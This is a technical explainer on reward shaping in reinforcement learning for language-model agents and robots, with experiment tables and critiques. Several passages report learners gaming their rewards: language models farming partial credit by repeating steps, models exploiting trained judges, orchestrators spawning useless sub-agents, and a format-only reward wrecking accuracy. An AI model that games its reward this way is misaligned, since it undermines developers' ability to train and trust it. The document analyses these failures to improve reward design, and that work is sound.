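R1-Zero could learn from rewards for correct, properly formatted answers because its base model already solved some of the problems. When a model almost never succeeds, a reward for success provides almost no information, and the main benefit of shaping is to provide more. How much shaping helps depends on how often the model succeeds at the start of training, and developers can also raise that rate without shaping.

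### When every attempt fails

Suppose a model solves a task 1% of the time and the training program samples eight answers. The chance that all eight fail is 0.99⁸, or about 92%. When that happens, all eight earn 0 and none beats the group's average, so the model learns nothing from that prompt under group-relative training. In most of the remaining cases, one answer is correct. Its advantage is about +2.65, while each of the seven failures gets −0.38.

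Sampling more answers helps, but 64 answers take eight times as much computing power as eight.

| Model's success rate on the task | Chance that all 8 answers fail | Chance that all 64 answers fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 94% |
| 1% | 92% | 53% |
| 5% | 66% | 4% |
| 10% | 43% | 0.1% |

Developers have three cheaper remedies, and only partial credit changes the reward.

**Partial credit** ranks failed attempts. If eight pieces of code all fail, but one passes nine tests out of ten and the rest pass three, training reinforces the one that passed nine. This helps if it leads to code that passes all ten, but not if the method that passes nine can never pass the tenth.

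Training can start with easier tasks that the model can already solve some of the time. At a 30% success rate, all eight answers to a task fail only about 6% of the time. The skill then has to carry over to the hard tasks.

**A better starting model** raises the success rate on the hard tasks themselves. An increase from 1% to 10% cuts the share of wasted groups from 92% to 43%. Getting a better model requires collecting good examples for it to imitate, or using a larger one.

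The film-quotation experiment by Clay and colleagues shows how much the starting point matters. With a reward only for the exact words, a model that produced the quotation in 3.5% of its answers before training produced it in 99.9% afterwards. Another went from 0.5% to 10%. Qwen3-8B, the largest of the group, never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples before training and never did afterwards.

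Clay and colleagues then gave partial credit based on edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn an answer into the quotation. The model that had started at 0.5% reached nearly 50%. But a model that had already learned the quotation through extra training produced the exact words less often with partial credit than with the sparse reward, probably because a close approximation received nearly as much reward as the exact quotation.

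### Four rewards for planning a trip

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of reward designs for language-model agents. It uses TravelPlanner, a benchmark that simulates a travel agency. The model receives a request, such as a seven-day trip for two people through three Texan cities, within a budget and without flights. It searches a local database for flights, restaurants, attractions and rooms, and writes an itinerary. Even Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, succeeded on only 11.8% of the requests.

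A program checks each itinerary against two groups of rules. Eight commonsense rules cover such things as invented hotels and repeated restaurants, and the hard constraints cover the budget and the traveller's stated preferences. A trip counts as a success only if it satisfies every rule in both groups. Wu and colleagues compared four rewards:

- The **dense** reward adds up all the sub-scores, including the fraction of rules satisfied in each group.
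- The **semi-sparse** reward gives 1 point for each group satisfied in full and 1 more for overall success, so an itinerary earns 0, 1 or 3.
- The **sparse** reward is 1 for success and 0 for anything else.
- The **staged** reward is dense for the first two passes through the training data, semi-sparse for the next two, and sparse for the last.

An itinerary that satisfies seven of the eight commonsense rules and three of four hard constraints earns 0.875 + 0.75 = 1.625 from the dense reward and nothing from the semi-sparse or sparse reward. All four rewards score only the finished itinerary, so even the dense reward doesn't show which search went wrong.

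In the behavioural sense of the term, some of this partial credit isn't shaping. A travel plan that repeats a restaurant is still useful, so a reward for it measures a partial result, but a plan that uses a nonexistent hotel is worth little, even if it satisfies many other rules.

Wu and colleagues trained models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on the same 1,000 requests, using GRPO with a group size of eight. They tested each model on 1,000 other requests. The table gives the percentage of successful trips.

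| Reward | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.9 | 12.2 | 19.7 |
| Dense | 33.1 | 47.0 | 62.8 |
| Semi-sparse | 30.1 | 48.2 | 58.9 |
| Sparse | 33.8 | 46.6 | 60.9 |
| Staged | 34.9 | 49.9 | 57.0 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that "sparse-only rewards are suboptimal", because the sparse reward did not perform best at any model size. They add that small models benefit from staged rewards and larger ones from dense rewards.

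The results are too close to support the claim about sparse rewards. The sparse reward trailed the best one by 1.1, 3.3 and 1.9 points. With 1,000 test requests, the gap between two equally good models has a standard error of about 2 points, so gaps of up to about 4 points could easily come from the choice of requests. That margin may be somewhat smaller because every model was tested on the same requests. Training also adds randomness, because two runs with the same reward sample different answers and produce different models. Wu and colleagues report a single figure for each combination, with no repeated runs or error bars, so the size of this effect is unknown.

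Failing to come first at any of the three sizes is also weak evidence. If all four rewards were equally good and their order was random, a given reward would miss first place at all three sizes with probability 0.75³, or about 42%.

Only two gaps in the table are larger than chance variation in the test set would easily explain. At 1.5 billion parameters, the staged reward beat the semi-sparse one by 4.8 points, and at 7 billion, the dense reward beat the staged one by 5.8. Neither gap involves the sparse reward. The table allows 18 pairwise comparisons of rewards, and about one in twenty would cross that threshold by chance.

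Training with the sparse reward tripled the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate, from 19.7% to 60.9%. The better-supported advantage of the staged reward is faster learning. The two smaller models improved faster with it, and the smallest made little clear progress early in training with the sparse reward. However, each learning curve comes from one run.

### Easier requests and a better start

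Other results from Wu and colleagues suggest that remedies that leave the reward unchanged had larger effects. Before any training on TravelPlanner, the three models succeeded on at most 0.1% of requests. At that rate, about 99% of groups of eight would have contained no success, and the sparse reward would have been nearly useless. Wu and colleagues first had the models imitate 1,198 successful attempts by a much larger model, which raised their success rates to 6.9%, 12.2% and 19.7%. If every request were equally hard, the share of groups without a success would then be 56%, 35% and 17%. The true shares were higher because requests vary in difficulty, but each model now had many groups to learn from, and the sparse reward's good results depend on this imitation training.

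The mix of tasks also mattered more than the reward. Wu and colleagues trained the 3-billion model with the staged reward on four sets of 1,000 requests:

| Training requests | Success on the test set |
|---|---|
| All easy | 45.3% |
| All medium | 41.1% |
| All hard | 25.9% |
| Easy, medium and hard in the ratio 4:3:3 | 49.9% |

Training on hard requests alone gave a score 24 points lower than training on the mixture, even though the staged reward gave partial credit for the first two passes. The mixed set presented all three levels together, so this result supports including easy tasks but doesn't show that they should come first.

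The training algorithm also affected performance. With the semi-sparse reward, the smallest model reached 30.1% using GRPO and 36.9% using DAPO, a variant that discards groups in which every answer earned the same reward. It reached 37.5% using ARPO, which branches off new attempts at points where the model is uncertain. Both gains over GRPO are larger than any difference in scores between reward designs at that size. At 7 billion parameters, however, GRPO beat both alternatives by more than 4 points.

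### Transfer to other tasks

Wu and colleagues also tested whether training had made the models better or worse at a different task. They gave the models a Wikipedia search tool and questions from seven benchmarks of factual knowledge. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Reward used on TravelPlanner | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 11.5 | 30.7 | 41.9 |
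| Dense | 24.3 | 31.6 | 36.7 |
| Semi-sparse | 25.6 | 34.2 | 42.9 |
| Sparse | 21.8 | 31.6 | 38.7 |
| Staged | 16.9 | 35.0 | 41.1 |

The 7-billion-parameter model trained with the dense reward was the best at travel planning, but its score on the questions fell from 41.9% to 36.7%. Wu and colleagues blame "overly dense rewards", which they think made the model fit the travel task too closely.

The drop is probably real for that model, because its accuracy fell on all seven benchmarks, although nearly half of the fall in the average comes from one of them, Bamboogle, where accuracy went from 53.6% to 37.6%. But the density of the reward doesn't explain the pattern well. The sparse reward also lowered the 7-billion model's average, by 3.2 points, while the semi-sparse reward, which lies between the two in density, raised it slightly. The dense reward improved accuracy in the smaller models,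 and more than doubled it at 1.5 billion parameters. A developer could reasonably conclude that success on the training task is a poor guide to performance on other tasks, and test each reward on those before choosing one.

### Rewards for each step

TravelPlanner's dense reward grades a finished plan in more detail. A process reward instead grades the steps that led to the plan, and usually comes from a process reward model.

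One of the problems that Clay and colleagues used makes a good example. It asks for the number of pairs of whole numbers x and y between −100 and 100 for which 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. A solution can proceed in four steps:

1. Factor the expression into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y) = 0.
2. Count the pairs with 3x + 2y = 0. There are 67.
3. Count the pairs with 4x − 3y = 0. There are 51.
4. Add the counts and subtract 1, because (0, 0) is in both. The answer is 117.

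If a model doesn't subtract 1, it answers 118. An outcome reward gives that answer 0, the same score as nonsense, while a process reward can give credit for the first three steps.

Developers can get labels to train the scorer in several ways. People can read solutions and mark each step as right or wrong, which is slow and expensive. A program can instead have a model finish a partial solution many times and use the fraction of correct results as the label. If 12 of 16 attempts that continue from step 2 reach the correct answer, 117, step 2 gets a label of 0.75. This method needs only an answer key, but the label depends on the model that finishes the solutions, because a strong model can recover from a bad step and a weak one can fail after a good one. Developers can also skip the training and ask an existing language model to judge each step.

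Training then has to convert the scores into rewards. If the reward for each step is its score, a longer solution can receive more total reward than a shorter one just because it has more steps. Rewarding the change in the score avoids this. Suppose the estimated chance of reaching the right answer is 0.04 at the start, 0.60 after the factoring and 0.20 after a slip in the counting. The factoring then receives +0.56 and the slip −0.40. These rewards have the form of undiscounted potential-based shaping.

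Much of the early evidence for process rewards came from using scorers to select solutions rather than to train models. In 2023, OpenAI researchers trained a scorer on steps that people had labelled, and used it to choose the best of many sampled solutions to each mathematics problem. The chosen solution was correct about 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a scorer trained on final results. A scorer that picks well from a fixed set of solutions may still fail as a reward, because reinforcement learning pushes the model towards solutions that the scorer overrates. In an earlier DeepMind study on grade-school problems, feedback on results alone produced about as many correct answers as feedback on steps, but with feedback on steps, fewer of the correct answers rested on faulty reasoning.

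Later results are mixed. DeepSeek abandoned process reward models while developing R1, partly because its models learned to exploit trained judges. But Clay and colleagues found a very large benefit in a small experiment. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only on the pair-counting problem. The process reward came from a language model that checked for five key parts of the solution and gave exponentially more reward for later ones. They sampled 128 answers from each trained model.

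| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | Outcome reward | Process reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| First trained on the correct answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| First trained to avoid the correct answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The unmodified model gave 118 correct answers with the process reward and 13 without it. The reward made almost no difference for the model that had already learned the answer. The model that had learned to avoid the answer earned increasing partial credit under the process reward, up to an average of about 0.6, but never reached 117. Partial credit therefore taught it the intermediate steps but not the last one.

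The experiment is an ideal case for process rewards because the judge was given the parts of this one solution and the model was tested on the same problem it trained on. A developer with 38,000 problems would need a judge that can recognise progress on all of them, including progress by methods nobody wrote down. The result refutes the claim that reinforcement learning can only make a model's existing successes more frequent, but it doesn't establish that process rewards beat verifiable rewards in ordinary training.

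### Learning step rewards from successes

Robotics offers a broader comparison. Tsao and colleagues, whose classifier distinguishes a robot's successful attempts from its failures, get their step labels for free, because every step inherits the result of its attempt. If f is the classifier's estimate that a given situation and action came from a success, the step earns

λ · log [ f / (1 − f) ]

within fixed limits, where λ is a weight. An estimate of 0.8 gives a logarithm of about +1.39, an estimate of 0.2 gives −1.39, and an estimate of 0.5 gives nothing.

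On the four simulated tasks with π₀, this process reward roughly halved the training steps needed to reach a 90% success rate. In another simulated kitchen, where a robot had to move objects from a counter to a cabinet, the process reward raised the success rate to about 90%, while training on success alone did not improve it.

The classifier kept learning from new successes throughout training. Tsao and colleagues also tried a version that treated only the successes from before fine-tuning as good examples, and it did worse. Penalising the steps typical of failures helped too. When the researchers mixed successful attempts into the set of failures, which weakens that penalty, the robot learned more slowly.

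Tsao and colleagues ran each simulated experiment three times, which makes these results more reliable than single runs. But they tested the method on robots doing short tasks with a clear moment of success, and they leave applying it to language models to future work.

### OpenAI Five and very long games

Sparse rewards were a problem in long games before they were a problem for language-model agents. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a program that played Dota 2, in which two teams of five fight to destroy each other's base. A match lasts about 45 minutes at 30 frames per second, and the program acted on every fourth frame, so it made about 20,000 decisions before the match was won or lost.

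OpenAI added penalties for dying and rewards for signs of progress, such as collecting gold and experience, killing opponents and damaging buildings. Most of these are means to winning, so they count as shaping under the behavioural usage. OpenAI also subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each player's. Without this, two teams that avoided each other and collected gold could both have earned high rewards.

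OpenAI had started with the one-against-one version of the game, where it tried training a player on wins and losses alone. As with AlphaZero, self-play produces wins at any skill level, so the all-fail problem doesn't arise. It is still hard to tell which of thousands of decisions caused a win. A one-against-one match is shorter and has no teammates to share the credit, so a trial on it can't show whether OpenAI Five needed its shaped reward for the full game.

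### Kimi K2.5's parallel agents

Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 to divide work among several agents. The main model, or orchestrator, can create sub-agents, give each one a subtask and combine their results. Only the orchestrator learns, and the sub-agents are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model, because a wrong final answer doesn't show whether the orchestrator or a sub-agent made the mistake.

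*Kimi K2.5* gives the orchestrator's reward as

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

Here r_perf measures the success and quality of the result, r_parallel rewards creating sub-agents, and r_finish rewards the share of subtasks that the sub-agents complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ fall to zero during training.

The parallel reward addresses what Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator stops delegating and does everything itself. Suppose that early in training it succeeds on 40% of tasks when it works alone and 30% when it delegates, because it has not yet learned to divide work well. If the only reward is 1 for success, working alone earns more on average, so the model delegates less and never gets the practice that would make it better at delegating. With a bonus of 0.2 for delegating, delegation earns 0.5 on average and working alone earns 0.4, so the model keeps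 practising.

An orchestrator can collect the parallel reward by creating many sub-agents without dividing the task usefully, a problem Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. The finish reward counters this by giving credit for subtasks that sub-agents complete. This remedy is imperfect because trivial subtasks are easy to complete.

Reducing both weights to zero removes the remaining incentive to delegate for its own sake. The model will keep delegating if delegation has reached a 60% success rate by then, because it produces better results, but the model can and should go back to working alone if the rate is still 30%.

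Moonshot also encouraged parallel work by limiting time, measured in *critical steps*. For each stage of a task, it adds the orchestrator's steps to those of the slowest sub-agent. If a 60-step search is split evenly among three sub-agents, and the orchestrator takes one step to assign the work and one to combine the results, the total is 22 critical steps. If one sub-agent gets 40 of the steps and the others get 10 each, the total is 42. Creating more sub-agents therefore helps only if it reduces the number of steps the slowest one takes. The limit reflects a real concern for users, who care how long they wait, and it still favours parallel work after the bonuses end.

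Moonshot reports that on broad web searches the finished system was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent and scored 79.0% on a combined measure of precision and recall, compared with 72.8% for the single agent. These figures don't compare training with and without the two bonuses, so they are evidence that using parallel agents helps, but not that shaping does.

Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, calls Moonshot's method the clearest public example of an orchestrator trained by reinforcement learning. But Zhang finds that outsiders cannot reproduce it independently, because Moonshot has not released enough about the training data, the optimiser or its tests of individual components. Moonshot has also not published its schedule for lowering the weights on the bonuses. Anyone copying the method has to guess when to remove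 them, and Zhang found no theory that would help. Removing the bonuses too early may lead the orchestrator to return to working alone, while keeping them too long gives it more time to learn to exploit them.

### Model strength and task length

Model strength and task length both affect the success rate. A rough calculation shows how they interact, assuming that every step is equally likely to succeed and that the task fails if any step fails.

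| Reliability per step | Steps in the task | Success rate | Chance that all 8 attempts fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 60% | Under 0.1% |
| 95% | 50 | 8% | 53% |
| 95% | 100 | 0.6% | 95% |
| 99% | 10 | 90% | Under 0.1% |
| 99% | 50 | 61% | Under 0.1% |
| 99% | 100 | 37% | 3% |

A model that gets each step right 95% of the time can learn a ten-step task from a sparse reward but learns almost nothing from a hundred-step one. Raising the per-step reliability to 99% makes the hundred-step task learnable without shaping. Real agents can notice and correct some mistakes, so their success rates fall more slowly with task length than they would if every mistake caused failure.

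A strong model on a short task has the opposite problem, because its attempts often all succeed. With 99% reliability per step and ten steps, all eight attempts succeed about 45% of the time, which gives group-relative training as little to learn from as eight failures. Partial credit can't help in those cases because there are no failures to rank, so the model needs harder tasks.

The experiments that bear on this account are consistent with it. Partial credit made a large difference to models that began with a success rate of a few per cent or less, such as those Clay and colleagues trained. It made little reliable difference to the travel planners, which began between 7% and 20%. But no fixed starting rate determines whether a model needs partial credit. In Clay and colleagues' experiments, a model that began at 3.5% learned the film quotation almost perfectly from a sparse reward, while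 one that began at 3.9% on the mathematics problem stalled at about 10%.

Longer attempts also make credit assignment harder, even when some succeed. Because GRPO treats every token in an answer alike, a successful attempt with 1,000 actions reinforces the useless ones too. Zhang argues that information about any single decision therefore becomes less reliable as attempts grow longer. Step rewards could help most with long attempts, but controlled evidence is also scarcest there. The travel planners imitated successful attempts that averaged about nine tool calls, whereas Moonshot reports that Kimi K2.5's agents can take up to 1,500 coordinated steps on one task.

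Before choosing a reward, the most useful quantity a developer can measure is the success rate on each training task, estimated from a few dozen attempts. If most tasks produce at least one success in every one or two groups of attempts, the reason to use shaping is faster training. If most tasks produce no successes, training needs some form of help, and the results on TravelPlanner suggest trying easier tasks and a better starting model before shaping.

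## How shaped rewards go wrong

The bonuses and partial credit that help a struggling learner can also make it worse at the task. An added term can change which policy is optimal, or be so easy to earn that the learner collects it and neglects everything else. The weights on the reward terms can imply trade-offs that nobody would accept. A reward that works with one learning algorithm can also fail with another.

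### A different policy becomes the best one

Suppose a language model answers 60% of a set of questions correctly when it reasons for 4,000 tokens, and 70% when it reasons for 12,000. If only correct answers earn a point, training favours the longer reasoning. Now the designer subtracts 0.02 for every thousand tokens:

- Short answers earn 0.60 − 4 × 0.02 = 0.52 on average.
- Long answers earn 0.70 − 12 × 0.02 = 0.46 on average.

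Training now favours the short answers, which are wrong more often. The long answers use 8,000 more tokens and add 0.10 to accuracy, so training favours the short ones once the penalty exceeds 0.0125 per thousand tokens. To keep the penalty below that threshold, the designer would have to know how accuracy depends on length, and that relationship differs from question to question.

*Learning to Learn from Context* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) shows a loss of this kind in a real model. The team trained a 35-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long documents and tested it on CL-bench, a set of 1,899 tasks that depend on rules and facts in a supplied document. Each task has a list of requirements, and an answer counts as correct only if it meets all of them. During reinforcement learning, however, the reward was the share of requirements met, as judged by another language model.

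This training made the model's reasoning and answers much longer. It also raised the failure rate on requirements not to make things up by about 2%. The team suspected that the model was writing more to satisfy more requirements, so they tried a length penalty. The penalty began at 8,000 tokens of reasoning and grew linearly until it cancelled the whole reward at 16,000.

| Training | CL-bench accuracy | Median reasoning, in tokens | Median answer, in tokens |
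|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.80% | 7,626 | 1,492 |
| Reward for the share of requirements met | 24.60% | 10,481 | 2,569 |
| The same reward with the length penalty | 20.91% | 4,012 | 1,754 |
| Half for the share met, half for meeting all | 22.80% | 14,398 | 2,116 |

The length penalty cut accuracy by 3.7 points. With 1,899 tasks, the difference between two equally good models has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the choice of tasks is unlikely to explain the gap. The comparison with the model before reinforcement learning is less certain, because that gap is only 1.9 points. *Learning to Learn from Context* reports one result for each reward, so the effect of randomness in training is unknown.

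The penalty applied only above 8,000 tokens, yet the median length fell to about 4,000. The model probably learned to be brief in general rather than to stop before the limit. If so, the penalty also shortened reasoning it was never meant to affect.

A reward closer to the real goal does not always work better, as the last row of the table shows. CL-bench counts only answers that meet every requirement, but when half the reward depended on this, the gain from reinforcement learning disappeared. The team thinks such answers were too rare to provide much feedback.

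A shorter answer can still be worth some loss of accuracy. At $10 per million tokens, the 8,000 extra tokens in the first example would cost 8 cents and raise the chance of a correct answer by ten percentage points, so they are worth buying if a correct answer is worth more than 80 cents. The penalty of 0.02 per thousand tokens would be right for a user who values a correct answer at 50 cents, but far too high for one who values it at $5.

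The remedy therefore depends on why the designer wants shorter answers. If users pay for the text or wait for it, the penalty should match the expense or delay. Potential-based shaping wouldn't help in that case, because it would leave the best length unchanged. If the aim is to remove padding, the designer can limit length only on problems the model already solves reliably, as Moonshot did with its token budgets.

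Detecting the loss requires measuring task performance separately from the shaped reward. Knox and colleagues warn that shaping can appear to help because it speeds up learning, even as it lowers the best performance the system can reach. They recommend reporting two returns, one with the shaping and one without. Of the eight papers on driving with shaped rewards that they examined in detail, only three reported any return. Most compared policies by other measures, such as how often they crashed, which makes it hard to tell whether a car crashed because training was incomplete or because crashing led to a higher return.

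### The learner collects the added term

The circling bicycle is the classic case of a learner that collects a bonus without doing the task. Language models can do the same when they are rewarded for format. In a small experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 grade-school math problems, with instructions to reason step by step and put the final answer between tags. One run rewarded only the use of tags, another rewarded only accuracy, and a third combined the two, with a weight of 0.3 for tags and 0.7 for accuracy.

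| Reward | Used the tags: before | After | Correct answers: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0.438 | 1.000 | 0.228 | 0.025 |
| Accuracy only | 0.390 | 0.062 | 0.258 | 0.335 |
| 0.7 accuracy, 0.3 format | 0.390 | 0.838 | 0.258 | 0.325 |

After 20 training steps with the format-only reward, the model used the tags in 97% of its answers, but its accuracy had fallen to 0.060. The reward did not depend on whether answers were correct, so training did nothing to preserve the model's arithmetic. With the accuracy-only reward, the model nearly stopped using the tags.

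The experiment used only one run per reward and 50 test problems, so small differences mean little. A program measured accuracy by taking the last number in the text as the answer. It agreed well with a language-model judge on the untrained model's answers, but it might score the format-only model's answers incorrectly because their style changed. Even so, the error in the measured fall would have to be enormous for the basic result to be wrong.

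Both measures improved under the combined reward, which gave accuracy most of the weight, so a format term does not have to ruin a model. This weighting is closer to what developers use. Mistral, for example, gave correctness nine times the weight of format in Magistral. But that ratio protects accuracy only on problems where some of the model's sampled answers are correct. If all the sampled answers to a problem are wrong, their rewards can differ only by format, so group-relative training on that problem reinforces only format.

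Partial credit for reasoning creates a similar incentive. Clay and colleagues write that language models trained on dense rewards often "farm" credit by repeating early steps that earn it. A model can also stop once it has collected a sizable share of the reward. For example, if each step earns 0.15, a model that stops after three steps has 0.45 and can gain only another 0.55 by finishing correctly.

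Clay and colleagues designed their reward for the pair-counting problem to prevent both. The five parts of the solution earned 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, so completing the first three earned only 0.20 and left 0.80 to gain. A correct final answer earned 1 regardless of the steps, and the near miss, 118, earned 0.6. They also subtracted 0.3 for repeating steps without reaching the right answer and 0.5 for not putting the final answer in a box, with a minimum total of 0. A model that completed the first three parts and then kept repeating steps without reaching the right answer would earn nothing.

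The rising step rewards make sense, but the repetition penalty may be partly redundant. The judge marked each part of the solution as present or absent, so writing the first step ten times earned the same 0.05 as writing it once. Repetition could increase the reward only by making the judge more likely to mark a part as present. Clay and colleagues did not report a run without the penalties, so their experiment doesn't show how often reward farming would have occurred without them.

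Each safeguard adds another shaping term, which can itself reward or penalise the wrong behaviour. The judge could misclassify a careful second check as circular reasoning and penalise an honest attempt that ended in a wrong answer. Moonshot's fix for spurious parallelism had a similar weakness.

A more general remedy is to remove the gain from repetition. The designer can reward each milestone only once, or subtract as much for moving away from the goal as the learner gained by approaching it. To find loopholes nobody anticipated, Knox and colleagues suggest taking an attempt with the unwanted behaviour and changing it just enough to remove that behaviour. If the original scores higher than the improved version, the reward probably has a loophole.

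They found no blatant loopholes in the driving rewards, and suggest that designers had already caught the obvious ones by watching trained cars and adjusting the reward. This supports using some trial and error, although it works only for behaviour that a designer notices.

### The weights express preferences nobody holds

A driving reward can be free of loopholes and still penalize a crash very lightly. Knox and colleagues tested for this by comparing a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Nearly everyone would choose the parked car over a certain crash.

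Nine of the ten rewards studied in detail could be tested this way, and seven gave the crash a higher return. The calculations use undiscounted returns and assume typical speeds and route lengths where the papers gave none. The table shows five of the nine. The second column shows how removing the terms that guide behaviour, such as penalties for leaving the lane, changes the crash's return.

| Task | Crash halfway | Crash, without guidance terms | Parked | Successful drive |
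|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's original driving task | 501 | 503 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Driving through a roundabout | 601.5 | 602.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Following directions through a town | 16,900 | 17,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Driving in a town with traffic lights | 599 | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Crossing an intersection with a clear view | −10.1 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

CARLA's reward gave 1 point for each metre of progress and subtracted only 0.00002 for total damage to the car, so driving 500 metres and then wrecking the car scored far higher than staying put. The roundabout reward subtracted 10 for a collision, but the car earned that much from speed in two time steps, or a fifth of a second.

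All seven rewards that favoured the crash included shaping, and the two that favoured the parked car did not. However, the second column suggests that shaping did not cause this pattern. Removing the guidance terms does not change the ranking in any of the four shaped examples, and in three of them the crash scores even higher, because the crashing car no longer loses points for leaving its lane.

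The same holds for the other three. One reward gave the car a bonus for keeping away from other vehicles. Without that bonus, the return for crashing falls from 175 to about −50, but the return for staying parked falls from −3,711 to about −6,411, so crashing still has the higher return. Another included a bonus for overtaking, which contributed only a few points to a return of over 600. The last was for a racing game and had no collision penalty, and Knox and colleagues rightly say that real-world safety standards should not apply to it.

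The main fault was therefore the weighting of speed or progress against collisions. Shaping may have contributed less directly, because a designer may keep the collision penalty low to get an untrained car to move at all. But these low penalties were permanent, and nobody had written down a true value to raise them to.

Rewarding speed is also open to dispute. Speed measures a result if passengers value each kilometre equally, but most want to reach their destination. If the reward is the fraction of the route completed, a car that always stops halfway averages 0.5 per trip, and so does a service that completes half its trips and cancels the others before they start. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the service that cancels, so rewarding partial progress misrepresents their preferences, whether or not it counts as shaping.

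#### How much risk the rewards accepted

The two rewards that passed the first test failed a stricter one. This test asks how often a car may crash before driving becomes worse than staying parked. If p is the chance of a successful trip, the reward is indifferent between driving and parking when

return(parked) = p · return(success) + (1 − p) · return(crash)

Knox and colleagues calculated the returns at an intersection with a clear view as −1 for not crossing, 0.8 for crossing successfully and −10.1 for crashing. Crossing and not crossing therefore have equal expected returns when the probability of success is p ≈ 0.835, or about five successful crossings for every crash. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so the break-even rate is one crash every 110 metres. For the other reward that passed the first test, for driving through a crowd, it is about one crash every kilometre.

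For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old drives between crashes. They multiplied the crash rate for US drivers of that age by 37 to account for the alcohol. Even the strictest of the nine rewards, the crowd reward, would allow a car to crash 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager.

The comparison is rough, because an intersection is more dangerous than an average stretch of road and the crash statistics include only collisions reported to the police, but these differences are too small to explain the gap. The intersection reward would need a collision penalty of about 180,000, instead of 10, to require 2,000 kilometres per crash. Neither of these two rewards contained any shaping, so the failure comes purely from the weighting, and removing shaping terms would not fix it.

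One remedy is to express every term in money and set the weights by what people pay to obtain or avoid each outcome. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million for its own decisions. At that rate, a one-in-a-million risk of killing someone costs $11.60, which a designer can compare with the cost of fuel and lost time. Knox and colleagues proposed this approach but had not found anyone using it to train self-driving cars. Some costs, such as a passenger's fear when the car brakes late, would still be hard to price.

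Realistic penalties may make learning harder, because a car that crashes often could learn to stay parked and never get the practice it needs. The papers reviewed did not test whether a better starting policy or a gradually rising penalty would prevent this.

### The reward fits only one learner

Designers who tune a reward by watching the behavior it produces are tuning it for a particular learning algorithm and its settings. Booth and colleagues studied the consequences in Hungry Thirsty, a small simulated world where an agent moves around a grid with food in one corner, water in another, and some walls in between. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is to go without hunger for as many of the 200 steps as possible.

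A reward function in this world consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Giving 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise measures the goal exactly. Other reward functions may add a hint, such as a small reward for not being thirsty.

#### The same rewards with different algorithms

Booth and colleagues found that a reward that works well with one discount factor may not work well with another. They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did at the real goal during training. Then they changed the discount factor and ranked the rewards again. The rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a Kendall's tau of only 0.07, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings, 0 means unrelated ones and −1 means opposite ones.

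The same problem appeared when they compared four learning algorithms on 107 rewards. For five of the six pairs of algorithms, the tau between their rankings of the rewards was between −0.08 and 0.13, and for the remaining pair it was 0.25. One reward gave an average total of 232,055 steps without hunger over 5,000 attempts with DDQN, which learns value estimates, and 107 with A2C, which trains a policy directly.

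These scores cover the whole of training, so they favour rewards that an algorithm learns from quickly, and the differences in the final policies may be smaller. But they show that whether a reward works can depend as much on the algorithm as on the reward. For both A2C and PPO, the best of the 107 rewards was the unshaped one. Similarly, with Wang's language-model household agents, the same shaping reward was ruinous or harmless depending on whether the algorithm divided by the standard deviation.

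#### Thirty experts in a gridworld

Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, to design a reward for Hungry Thirsty. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and the ten best results earned a $10 bonus. They tried about four rewards on average.

Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted it. Booth and colleagues count a submitted reward as overfitted if an earlier reward by the same person did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN for one that scored 1,031.

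The 68% figure is easy to overstate. The threshold for "clearly better" was 20,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 attempts, an average of four steps per 200-step attempt. A participant with three discarded rewards also had nine chances to cross it, one for each combination of reward and algorithm. The test replaced the participants' own algorithms and settings with standard ones, so a final reward could fail it and still have been the best choice for its designer's learner. The figure shows that these rewards often did not carry over to other learners, which matters most to someone who later changes the algorithm.

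More seriously, 16 of the 30 participants (53%) submitted a reward that failed to encode the task. With food and water in opposite corners, the best policy under their reward did worse at the real goal than the best policy under the unshaped reward. The fault is in the reward itself, so changing the algorithm would not correct it. Only five participants' rewards failed when food and water were in adjacent corners, so a designer who tested only an easy layout could have missed the problem.

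Most participants made the mistake by rating how good each situation was without adding up the rewards over time. One chose these values:

| Situation | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Not hungry but thirsty | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 |

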